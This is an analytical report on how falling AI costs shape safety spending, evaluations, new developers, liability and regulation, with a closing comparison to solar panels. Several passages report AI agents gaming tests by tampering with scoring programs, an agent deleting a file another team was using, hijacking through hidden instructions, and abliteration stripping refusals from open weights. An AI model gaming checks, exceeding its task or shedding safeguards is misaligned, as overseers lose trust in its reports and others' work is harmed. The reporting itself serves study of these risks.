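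These gains didn't carry over fully to other settings. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

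In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best method, which needed only about 2,000 training examples, had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the safety benchmarks. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

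Those benchmarks cover a narrow set of failures, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. In the wider project, which covered ten kinds of failure, a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts but warns that this might not hold for future models. Automated research is cheap per hour, but people still have to decide what to measure and whether to trust the results.

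### Tests of long tasks

Automated tests become expensive when the model has to work through a long task. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks. An agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so a reliable result takes several attempts. Running each task eight times would cost about $320,000.

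Prices for newer models are in the same range. *Video2World* (2026) had coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, which cost about $14 a task with Claude Fable 5.1 and $6 with GPT-6 Astra. One pass through its 222 tasks would cost about $3,100 with Fable and $1,300 with Astra. These benchmarks measure general ability, but many tests for dangerous abilities also involve long agent tasks and have the same kinds of cost.

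Testers have few ways to cut costs. For benchmarks made of simple questions, researchers can cut computing a hundredfold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, Hugging Face estimates that choosing fewer tasks yields at best a 2- to 3.5-fold saving. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a run's outcome from its early steps, which saves a substantial number of tokens while roughly preserving agents' measured success rates. This method may suit safety tests less well, because a dangerous ability might show up only near the end of a long run.

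Models solve a meaningful share of tasks only late in a run. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI, the British institute, raised the limit on each run from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens let them reach the same rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models usually do better at large compute budgets, where they solve harder tasks. A low limit could therefore hide more of a model's ability with each new release.

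AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the institute normally repeats each task ten times, so a set of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. If every run used a billion tokens at the same average price per token, the 78 tasks would cost about $156,000.

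The total cost of testing a new model can easily rise while AI in general gets cheaper. AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing 5.9-fold a year. The tokens needed rise with task length raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so testing at the limit of models' abilities takes 3.5 to 5.9 times as many tokens each year. Testers have to run the newest model at the frontier price, which rose in 2026, so they don't get the five- to tenfold annual fall in the price of a fixed level of capability, which would roughly cover the extra tokens or more. Cheaper cached input offsets some of the increase.

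$320,000 is trivial for a company as rich as Anthropic but a serious obstacle for universities and nonprofit testers. Hugging Face argues that if only the leading developers can afford reliable evaluations, outside checks on their claims will be partial or missing.

### People, laboratories and calendar time

A human trial is often the most direct way to find out whether AI helps a beginner do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet on five laboratory tasks. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, and needed a secure laboratory, approval from an ethics board, and advice from experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. By the time its results came out in February 2026, developers had released several newer models.

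Cheaper tokens don't reduce any of that time. An eight-week trial takes almost as long as the 60 days for which Claude Opus 5 was Anthropic's current Opus model. After running the trial, METR (2026) concluded that such studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It proposed running them separately, ideally every six months, to check whether cheaper benchmarks are accurate. It said the main barrier to running more of them was a shortage of talent, especially people who can organize a trial well.

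Biorisk evaluations can also be expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that a human trial large enough to give clear results costs millions. A $5 million trial would equal 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, but about 40% of MiniMax's gross profit from the first nine months of 2025.

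Expert testing of safeguards can become more expensive as the safeguards improve. AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to bypass one model's safeguards as it had needed for a model released six months earlier. This is good for safety, but testers must also work much longer before a failure to find a weakness is informative. If experts cost $200 an hour, the 1,700 hours of testing on Anthropic's final filter would cost about $340,000, regardless of token prices.

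Some materials are expensive too. The testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would have to bid against foreign governments. One AI developer suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper for the tester but could put other people's systems at risk.

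The cost of security staff may not fall along with AI prices. AI can do some of their routine work, such as reading logs, but it also makes attacks cheaper, so a developer may still need as many people to protect its models' weights.

### Safety's share of revenue

The effect on a developer's budget depends on how these costs combine:

safety's share of revenue = (F + vQ) ÷ (pQ) = F ÷ (pQ) + v ÷ p

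Here F is the fixed cost of safety, v is the safety cost per million tokens, p is the price per million tokens and Q is the volume in millions of tokens. The first term shrinks as revenue grows. The second depends only on whether the safety cost per token falls as fast as the price.

Suppose a developer sells 100 trillion tokens at $10 per million. It spends $20 million on experts and 20 cents per million tokens on a filter. The price then falls by 80%, to $2, and the filter's cost falls by the same proportion, to 4 cents, but the experts still cost $20 million.

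| | Before | After, same volume | After, ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $200 million | $2,000 million |
| Experts | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Filter | $20 million | $4 million | $40 million |
| Total safety spending | $40 million | $24 million | $60 million |
| Safety's share of revenue | 4% | 12% | 3% |

If volume stays flat, safety spending triples as a share of revenue even though the developer spends 40% less on safety, so a rising share doesn't prove greater effort. The share falls if volume grows tenfold, even though safety spending rises by half. It returns to 4% if volume grows fivefold, which is just enough to restore revenue. At the elasticity of 1.1 estimated from OpenRouter sales, volume would grow 5.9-fold and the share would be 3.7%.

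Safety takes a much larger share of gross profit if margins shrink too. If serving costs $4 per million tokens without the filter before the price cut, gross profit is $600 million, and the $40 million safety bill takes 7% of it. If the serving cost falls only to $1.60, gross profit at the same volume is $40 million, and the $24 million safety bill takes 60% of it. Even with ten times the volume, safety takes 15% of gross profit.

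Growth in volume spreads a fixed cost over more tokens, but it doesn't reduce a per-token cost. If the filter still cost 20 cents after the price cut, it would take 10% of revenue at any volume. Human review is the most likely example of a per-token cost that doesn't fall. If a person checked one request in 2,000, at $1 a check, review would add 0.05 cents to the cost of the average request. For the request described earlier, that is 0.5% of the ten cents Anthropic charges on Claude Opus 5.5, but 14% of the 0.35 cents OpenAI charges on GPT-6 Luna. The sellers of the cheapest models therefore have the strongest reason to rely entirely on automated filters.

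### Whether the saving buys more safety

A developer that can do the same safety work for less money may keep the difference. The compute that Anthropic's early filter used would run more than 20 filters like the later one, but a developer doesn't have to add any. The developer could also extend the filter to models that had none, or use the savings to match a rival's price. Developers don't publish the figures needed to tell which of these they choose.

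Even when compute is cheaper, chips used for safety research are unavailable for other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take extra safety compute from its customers or from its capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also postpones the benefits to customers. In Gan's baseline, taking compute mainly from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and the best rule that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured.

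Lower AI prices can also increase the amount of testing a developer needs to do. Suppose testers want to know what a criminal could achieve with $1,000 worth of AI. At 20 cents per million tokens, roughly the average in AISI's runs, $1,000 buys 5 billion tokens. After an 80% price cut it buys 25 billion, so the testers have to use five times as many tokens and each run still costs them $1,000. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. If that pattern held, a fivefold increase, which is about 2.3 doublings, would raise the success rate by about 2.3 times that amount.

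Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when given far more compute per task than they used in training. If so, a developer can't assume that the compute limit it set in training marks the limit of what the model can do, and there may be no natural point at which to stop adding compute.

Cottier suggests in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year, and that skipping it would make the effects of newly cheap abilities hard to foresee. In an example from Epoch AI, the first AI able to do a certain complex programming job needs $50,000 to do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A tester who capped every run at $1,000 would not see the ability until it was nearly within everyone's reach.

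A price cut can make old test results out of date. After OpenAI cut Luna's price in July, anyone with a fixed budget could run the model for five times as long. Tests from before the launch would cover that longer use only if the testers had allowed for a budget five times as large as the original price implied.

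## Cheaper development and the arrival of new developers

Falling costs can make AI riskier even if no existing developer spends less on safety, because new developers can enter the field and may be less careful. Their entry depends on the cost of training a model, rather than the cost of serving it, which determines who can afford to use it. Training a model to label ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

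### How capabilities spread

Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better training methods improve f_a. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because it now costs less. The performance effect gives each developer a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead and to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

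If the training cost of a capability falls by a factor of k each year, a developer with a budget of B can afford a capability that first cost C after ln(C/B)/ln(k) years. The ImageNet figures imply that k is about 3.8. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell roughly tenfold in two years, which implies that k is about 3.2. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, so at these rates a company with $5 million could have trained an equivalent model 2.3 to 2.6 years later.

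Open-weight models let newcomers catch up sooner, since they can download a model instead of training their own. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese open-weight model, released in June, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

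A leading developer that discovers a dangerous ability may therefore have less than a year before anyone can download it. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that time to warn governments and build defenses, for instance by using the better model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a much better model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design. The leader also has to notice the ability first, and a week of testing may not be enough.

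Leading developers can keep their advantage longer by keeping their training methods secret, designing their own chips and spending more each year. They lose it where extra performance stops being useful. For example, followers can catch up once a model recognizes handwritten digits almost perfectly.

### How entry changes the average

Suppose existing developers have one serious incident per billion requests, and a new developer has five. If the newcomer takes 30% of the market, the average rises to 2.2 per billion, although nobody has cut safety spending.

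Newcomers aren't necessarily less careful. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now ranks first in the best-known safety comparison.

The average can also be the wrong measure. A criminal who wants help making a weapon will look for whichever developer provides it, so for deliberate misuse the weakest safeguards matter most. For a disaster that any developer could cause, the risks add up. If three developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing one, the combined chance is about 3%. If three more enter with a 5% chance each, it rises to about 17%.

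### Companies with little to lose

Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* explains why small companies may take too little care even when the law makes them pay for harm. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court might award. It then ignores the part it can't pay.

A developer worth $50 million might have a model with a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Testing that costs $2 million would halve that chance and reduce the expected harm by $10 million, so it is well worth doing. But the developer can lose only its $50 million, so testing would reduce its own expected loss by just $500,000, and on financial grounds it would skip the tests.

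The result also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a developer that does the tests owes nothing. The table shows how much developers of different sizes save in expected damages by doing the $2 million of testing.

| Developer's worth | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
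|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| $200 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| $1 billion or more | $10 million | $20 million |

The developer needs to be worth more than $200 million to gain from testing under strict liability, but only more than $100 million under negligence. The negligence rule works only if a court can tell that the developer skipped the tests, which is harder when the developer keeps its safety work secret.

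A judgment-proof company may also sell products that shouldn't be on the market at all. Even after testing, the model in this example causes $10 million of expected harm, but the developer expects to pay only $500,000. It will sell the model if its profit before that payment is more than $500,000.

A price war can make this problem worse. If it cuts a developer's worth from $300 million to $150 million, the developer no longer gains from testing under strict liability. This is similar to the loss of reputation rent, except that the developer would lose its value to a court rather than to departing customers.

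Not every newcomer is judgment-proof. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value was $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. It could probably raise $1 billion to pay damages, though a foreign claimant might have trouble collecting. Small companies that adapt or host other developers' models are less likely to be able to pay, and no developer could cover the damages from a large enough catastrophe.

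### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers in July. Seven experts scored them on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table gives the overall results and those for three of the six areas. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
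|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The average score is 1.27. Without Mistral, which the previous edition did not grade, it would be 1.39, so adding one weak developer lowers the average by about 8%.

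Low prices are partly correlated with low grades. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for advanced products. All three Chinese companies in the index got a D- or worse. But a shortage of money can't fully explain the low grades, because Alibaba is one of China's richest technology companies, and Elon Musk's xAI, which got an F, has spent billions on chips. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. The American price cuts of the summer can't explain the grades either, because the evidence behind the grades predates them.

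Ten of the index's 37 indicators are about sharing information, so a developer that does careful work without publishing it will score badly. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI. Tests of the models themselves are a useful check on the index.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for bypassing safeguards. But when testers stated no malicious purpose, it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on a web browser's code. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It was better than other open-weight models, but worse than closed American ones, at resisting hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent.

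The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found that Moonshot's safeguards did not stop its K3 model from attempting offensive cyber work. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models are more capable, reaching step 28.5 on average to K3's 17, but they normally come with filters.

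K3 cost more than GPT-6 Sol did in September, so its weak safeguards are hard to attribute to a low price.

### Whether price explains the differences

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes test results for many models. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines both sources' results.

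| Model | Place in its developer's range | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's top line | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI's cheaper line | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's top line | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's cheaper line | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Older and more expensive than Opus 5.5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google's newest generation | 8.0% to 19.5% |
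| Four open-weight models | Various developers | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI, closed weights | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's previous generation, low-priced | 62.8% |

The low-priced Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tests, lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the other poor performers. Price does not seem to explain these results. OpenAI's two lines differ by 0.3 percentage points and Anthropic's do not differ at all, while the gap between developers is as large as 50 points. Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Opus 5, which costs more.

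The developer and the model's age therefore explain more than its price does. Google's Flash is the only cheap model that did far worse than its developer's more expensive ones, but it is also a generation older, and the published results can't separate the effect of price from that of age. The estimates are also imprecise. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Results for misuse are similar. A single attempt to get past the safeguards against biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.1 Terra, from OpenAI's middle-priced line, was the hardest of 24 models to break in a public contest that Gray Swan held in November. But cheating rates are a poor guide to other weaknesses. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions.

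A better test would use the 54 models that Gray Swan has evaluated for chemical and biological misuse. Researchers could estimate how the success rate of attacks varies with price among models that the same developer released at about the same time. If attacks consistently succeeded more often on cheaper models, price pressure would be a plausible cause, though small models may also be harder to train well.

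### Safeguards that reached cheaper models

In 2026, Anthropic extended safeguards from an expensive model to cheaper ones. Claude Fable 5, released in June, had filters that passed risky requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at less than half of Fable's price. Nolan reports that it had the tier of safeguards Anthropic had previously reserved for Fable 5.1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released six days later, was the first model in the cheaper Sonnet line to have cyber safeguards (Constantin, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026).

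The spread wasn't steady. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July at half the price of Fable 5 and expected its filters to intervene about 85% less often, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model*. Many users had complained that Fable's restrictions made it unusable for some tasks.

The models' abilities explain their safeguards better than their prices do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes Opus 5 as weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards that only selected organizations can use. But Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Opus 5.5's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic seems to have matched the safeguards to each model's abilities, and the low price of Opus 5.5 did not prevent that.

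Anthropic's choices don't show what other developers would do, and some of its safeguards also protect its profits. Sonnet 5.5's safeguards, for example, include measures against distillation, which make it harder for rivals to train cheap imitations.

### What open weights take out of the developer's hands

Opus 5.5's protection depends heavily on filters outside the model. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without these filters, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A developer that runs its own model can put filters between the model and every customer, improve them after an attack, and ban customers who misuse the model.

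A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. The model then runs on other people's machines, and whoever runs it decides whether to pay for a filter. Users can also remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern in the model's internal calculations associated with refusing and edits the weights to remove it. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

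CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its paid service, but tested the American models with their developers' filters on. That is the right comparison for someone choosing between a download and a paid service, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully, because part of the gap comes from the filters.

A developer also can't take back published weights. By March 2026, other people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Luong. Only safety work that changes the weights themselves, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, survives publication. The developer has to pay for this work for each model and get it right before release.

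Open weights also have safety benefits, since outside researchers can examine a model without its developer's permission. These benefits don't require every model to be open, and Pilz and colleagues mention proposals to give researchers controlled access instead.

### Minimum standards, and who is exempt

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Less careful newcomers could therefore lower established developers' standards as well as the industry average. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

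Legal standards avoid the judgment-proof problem because a regulator can fine a company for skipping a test even if no accident happens. A developer worth $50 million can't pay $1 billion in damages for an accident, but it can pay a $5 million fine.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and only they face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation. Z.ai's 2025 revenue would exempt it from the stricter rules. If its revenue keeps doubling every year, as CAISI says it has since 2022, it will pass $500 million in 2028.

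Even for large developers, the California law mostly requires disclosure. Developers write their own plans, so a company with a weak plan can comply with the law as long as it publishes the plan and follows it.

The European Union's AI Act sets more of a minimum standard for safety. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Low revenue does not exempt a developer, although small companies may use simpler ways to comply. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold have the same safety duties, while those with open-weight models below it are excused from some paperwork.

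The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a small developer, €2 million of required testing is worth paying for if skipping it carries more than a 13% chance of a €15 million fine. The law's effect on newcomers therefore depends on how often the Commission catches violations.

Thresholds based on compute become less effective as training methods improve. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of six operations per token for each active parameter. That is a third of the European threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, and a model first took 10^26 operations, a model of the same ability would take 10^25 about two years later. The access effect therefore brings in new developers and moves them below the thresholds. The European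 Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but this helps only if it identifies the model in time.

China requires companies, including small ones, to pass a security assessment before they offer many public AI services. The assessment mostly covers political and other illegal content. The Future of Life Institute faults Chinese developers for leaving the government to deal with the most serious risks.

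### Liability and insurance

Ordinary negligence law in the United States applies to developers of every size, but it has the limit Shavell described. Europe's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It has no general exemption for small companies, but it excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In Shavell's example, strict liability gives small developers less reason to test than negligence does, so the directive may do more to compensate victims of large companies than to make small developers careful.

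Insurance could make a small developer take the whole harm into account, but the developer has little reason to buy it. Without testing, fair insurance against the $1 billion accident costs 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million a year. An uninsured developer expects to lose only $1 million a year, because an accident would cost it no more than its own $50 million. It will therefore buy full coverage only if the law or a customer requires it, and neither the California law nor the AI Act does.

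Compulsory insurance encourages care if insurers can recognize it and charge careful developers less. Halving the risk would then save the developer $10 million in premiums, five times the cost of the tests. If insurers can't tell the difference, everyone pays the same premium, and it gives no one a reason to be careful. Insurers may also refuse to cover the largest risks, as Anthropic warned its investors. A $10 million premium would keep out even careful companies if their profits were smaller than that. This might be justified for a model this dangerous, but not for an ordinary chatbot.

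### What buyers can demand

Large customers can require test results or insurance in their contracts. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, announced an agreement for CAISI to help the government's central purchasing agency evaluate AI before federal offices use it. Newcomers that want government business would then have a commercial reason to pass the tests. Private buyers could copy such requirements if they were public, but *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that the White House chose not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

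Independent results such as Gray Swan's make it easier for a business to reject an agent that cheats or follows hidden instructions. But buyers' requirements, like reputation, mostly protect the buyers. They also don't constrain people who download a model for free, including those who want it because it lacks safeguards.

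## Solar panels, batteries and DNA synthesis

The prices of solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and synthetic DNA have all fallen by at least 95% since their markets were young. Like AI developers, the makers of these products could save money by doing less for safety or durability, and there are many more years of evidence about what these makers did.

Most of that evidence comes as failure rates, such as fires per unit of battery capacity. The total harm also depends on how much of the product people use:

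total harm = units in use × failures per unit × average harm per failure

If the failure rate drops by 80% while use grows tenfold, the number of failures doubles. The rate is a better measure of how well companies make a product, but the total matters more to the people the product can hurt.

### Solar panels: cheaper, more powerful and easier to break

The solar industry's technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), puts the learning rate for panels at 26% between 1976 and 2025. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) gives 26.7%. Panels sold for about 9 cents per watt at the end of 2025, or $54 for a large 600-watt panel. Manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts by then and were adding about 700 a year, so the total will double in around four and a half years. At the historical learning rate, prices would fall by 6% or 7% a year in the meantime.

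The roadmap's learning rate is based on prices, so it partly reflects manufacturers' profit margins. The rate was 24.9% two editions earlier. It rose after prices plunged in 2023 and 2024, a fall that ITRPV attributes partly to overcapacity. Some of the apparent learning therefore came from manufacturers accepting lower profits.

Solar manufacturers' margins shrank severely. By the end of 2025, factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of panels a year, twice what they shipped, and Caixin's *China's Solar Price War Keeps Longi in the Red* (2026) puts Chinese capacity at nearly double world demand. Longi's gross margin for 2025 was 0.81% and Trina's was 1.02%, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). TaiyangNews' *JinkoSolar Ships 86 GW Modules In FY2025; Reports Annual Loss* reports that JinkoSolar's gross margin fell from 10.9% to 2.2% in a year. Yicai Global's *Chinese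 PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026) puts the combined losses of six large manufacturers, including these three, at about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, although five of the six lost less in the third quarter than in the second. AI margins have been far wider, at 42% or more for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 and 12% even for MiniMax in 2024.

Laboratory failures rose over the same years. Kiwa PVEL, an independent laboratory, exposes panels to heat, damp, hail and mechanical loads and publishes a yearly scorecard. The share of manufacturers with at least one failed test rose from 66% in the 2024 edition to 83% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Module reliability scorecard reveals widespread quality risk* (2025), and to 87% in 2026, according to Kiwa PVEL's *Exploring the Rise of PV Module Failures and Their Potential Causes* (2026). The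 failure rate by panel design rose from 26% in PVEL's *Failures in Testing* (2022) to 61% in 2026.

Part of that increase may come from changes in the tests and in which manufacturers took part. The laboratory added a test for damage from ultraviolet light, which gives each panel another chance to fail. Participation is voluntary, and 15 manufacturers in the 2024 edition did not return the next year. Results from a single test are more comparable across years. In the mechanical load test, 7% of models failed in the 2023 and 2024 editions and 20% in 2025, so panels probably did become more fragile.

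Other qualities improved. The November update, Kiwa PVEL's *The 2026 PV Module Reliability Scorecard* (2026), reports higher energy yields and smaller power losses in several tests. It also reports that faults in the junction box, which connects a panel to its cables and can start a fire, affected 30% of manufacturers in 2022 and 21% in 2026. But only one of 311 top-scoring designs did well in all eight tests.

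The qualities that improved most are the ones buyers can easily measure. *Degradation and Failure Modes in New Photovoltaic Cell and Module Technologies* (Köntges, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can determine a panel's price and performance with little effort, while durability is much harder to know. Gradual power loss takes years to show up outdoors. In the *PV Lifetime Project* (2026), a field study by the US national laboratory NLR, one type of panel had lost 5% of its output since 2019, and another had lost 3.2% in its first year and a half. By the time such results are clear, the manufacturer may have stopped selling the design.

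### Why the glass breaks

Large panels used to have a single sheet of glass 3.2 millimeters thick. Most now have a sheet on each side, usually 2 millimeters thick. Since about 2021, owners have found broken glass in panels that showed no sign of hail, stones or storms. Köntges and colleagues describe sites where 5% to 10% of the rear sheets broke within two years. In the worst case in PV Tech's *New tests needed to explain high breakage rates*, half the panels had broken glass after nine months.

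*Tough Break* (Silverman, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024) explains why thin glass is more sensitive. Heat treatment compresses the surface of the glass, which stops small flaws from growing. The compressed layer extends about 20% of the way into the sheet, so it is 0.64 millimeters deep in the old glass and 0.4 millimeters deep in the new. A scratch 0.5 millimeters deep could therefore crack the new glass, but not the old, even with no load on it.

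The standard load test rarely catches the problem because it uses one panel. If 5% of panels would break in the field, a test that perfectly reproduced field conditions would still pass a single panel 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of seeing at least one break, the laboratory would need

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 45 panels

Tests can also raise false alarms. Köntges and colleagues cite a panel that lost 28% of its power in a high-voltage test in the dark, but less than 3% when the laboratory added the ultraviolet light the panel would receive outdoors.

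In pv magazine's *Solar industry cost cutting sparks record wave of spontaneous glass breakage* (2026), Tristan Erion-Lorico of Kiwa PVEL blames cost cutting for the breakage. He says manufacturers thinned the glass, frames and inner plastic layers so much that "we have eroded the safety margins". But Silverman and colleagues found no single cause, and they think manufacturers can make 2-millimeter glass that doesn't break this way. Several of their explanations involve cost pressure, including rougher finishing of the glass edges and weaker mounts. They also point to the growing size of panels.

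Unexplained breakage began about two years before prices plunged, which suggests that thin margins weren't the original cause. Buyers also wanted cheaper and lighter panels. Pradeep Kheruka, chairman of the Indian glassmaker Borosil, told pv magazine that customers drove the change to thinner glass, and *Growing Panes* describes both manufacturers and buyers as trying to minimize costs. But load-test failures jumped in 2025, which fits the idea that the margin collapse made the problem worse. Researchers could test this by comparing each listed manufacturer's margin with its later test results, as Rose did with airlines' profits and accidents.

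### Who pays for a broken panel

Most of the harm falls on the owner of the solar farm. VDE, a German testing organization, gives the example of a 100-megawatt farm with 600-watt panels. If 2% of the panels break, the owner has to replace 3,333.

Thinner glass may still be a sensible purchase. Suppose replacing a broken panel costs $150 with labor, and thin glass causes 5% of panels to break. The expected cost is $7.50 per panel, or 14% of the $54 price. An owner who saves more than that on the panel and its installation comes out ahead, but owners usually can't make this comparison because they don't know the breakage rate when they buy. Elizabeth Palmiotti, a researcher on *Tough Break*, told pv magazine that there is no glass standard specific to solar panels, so manufacturers don't report the strength of their glass in a useful way.

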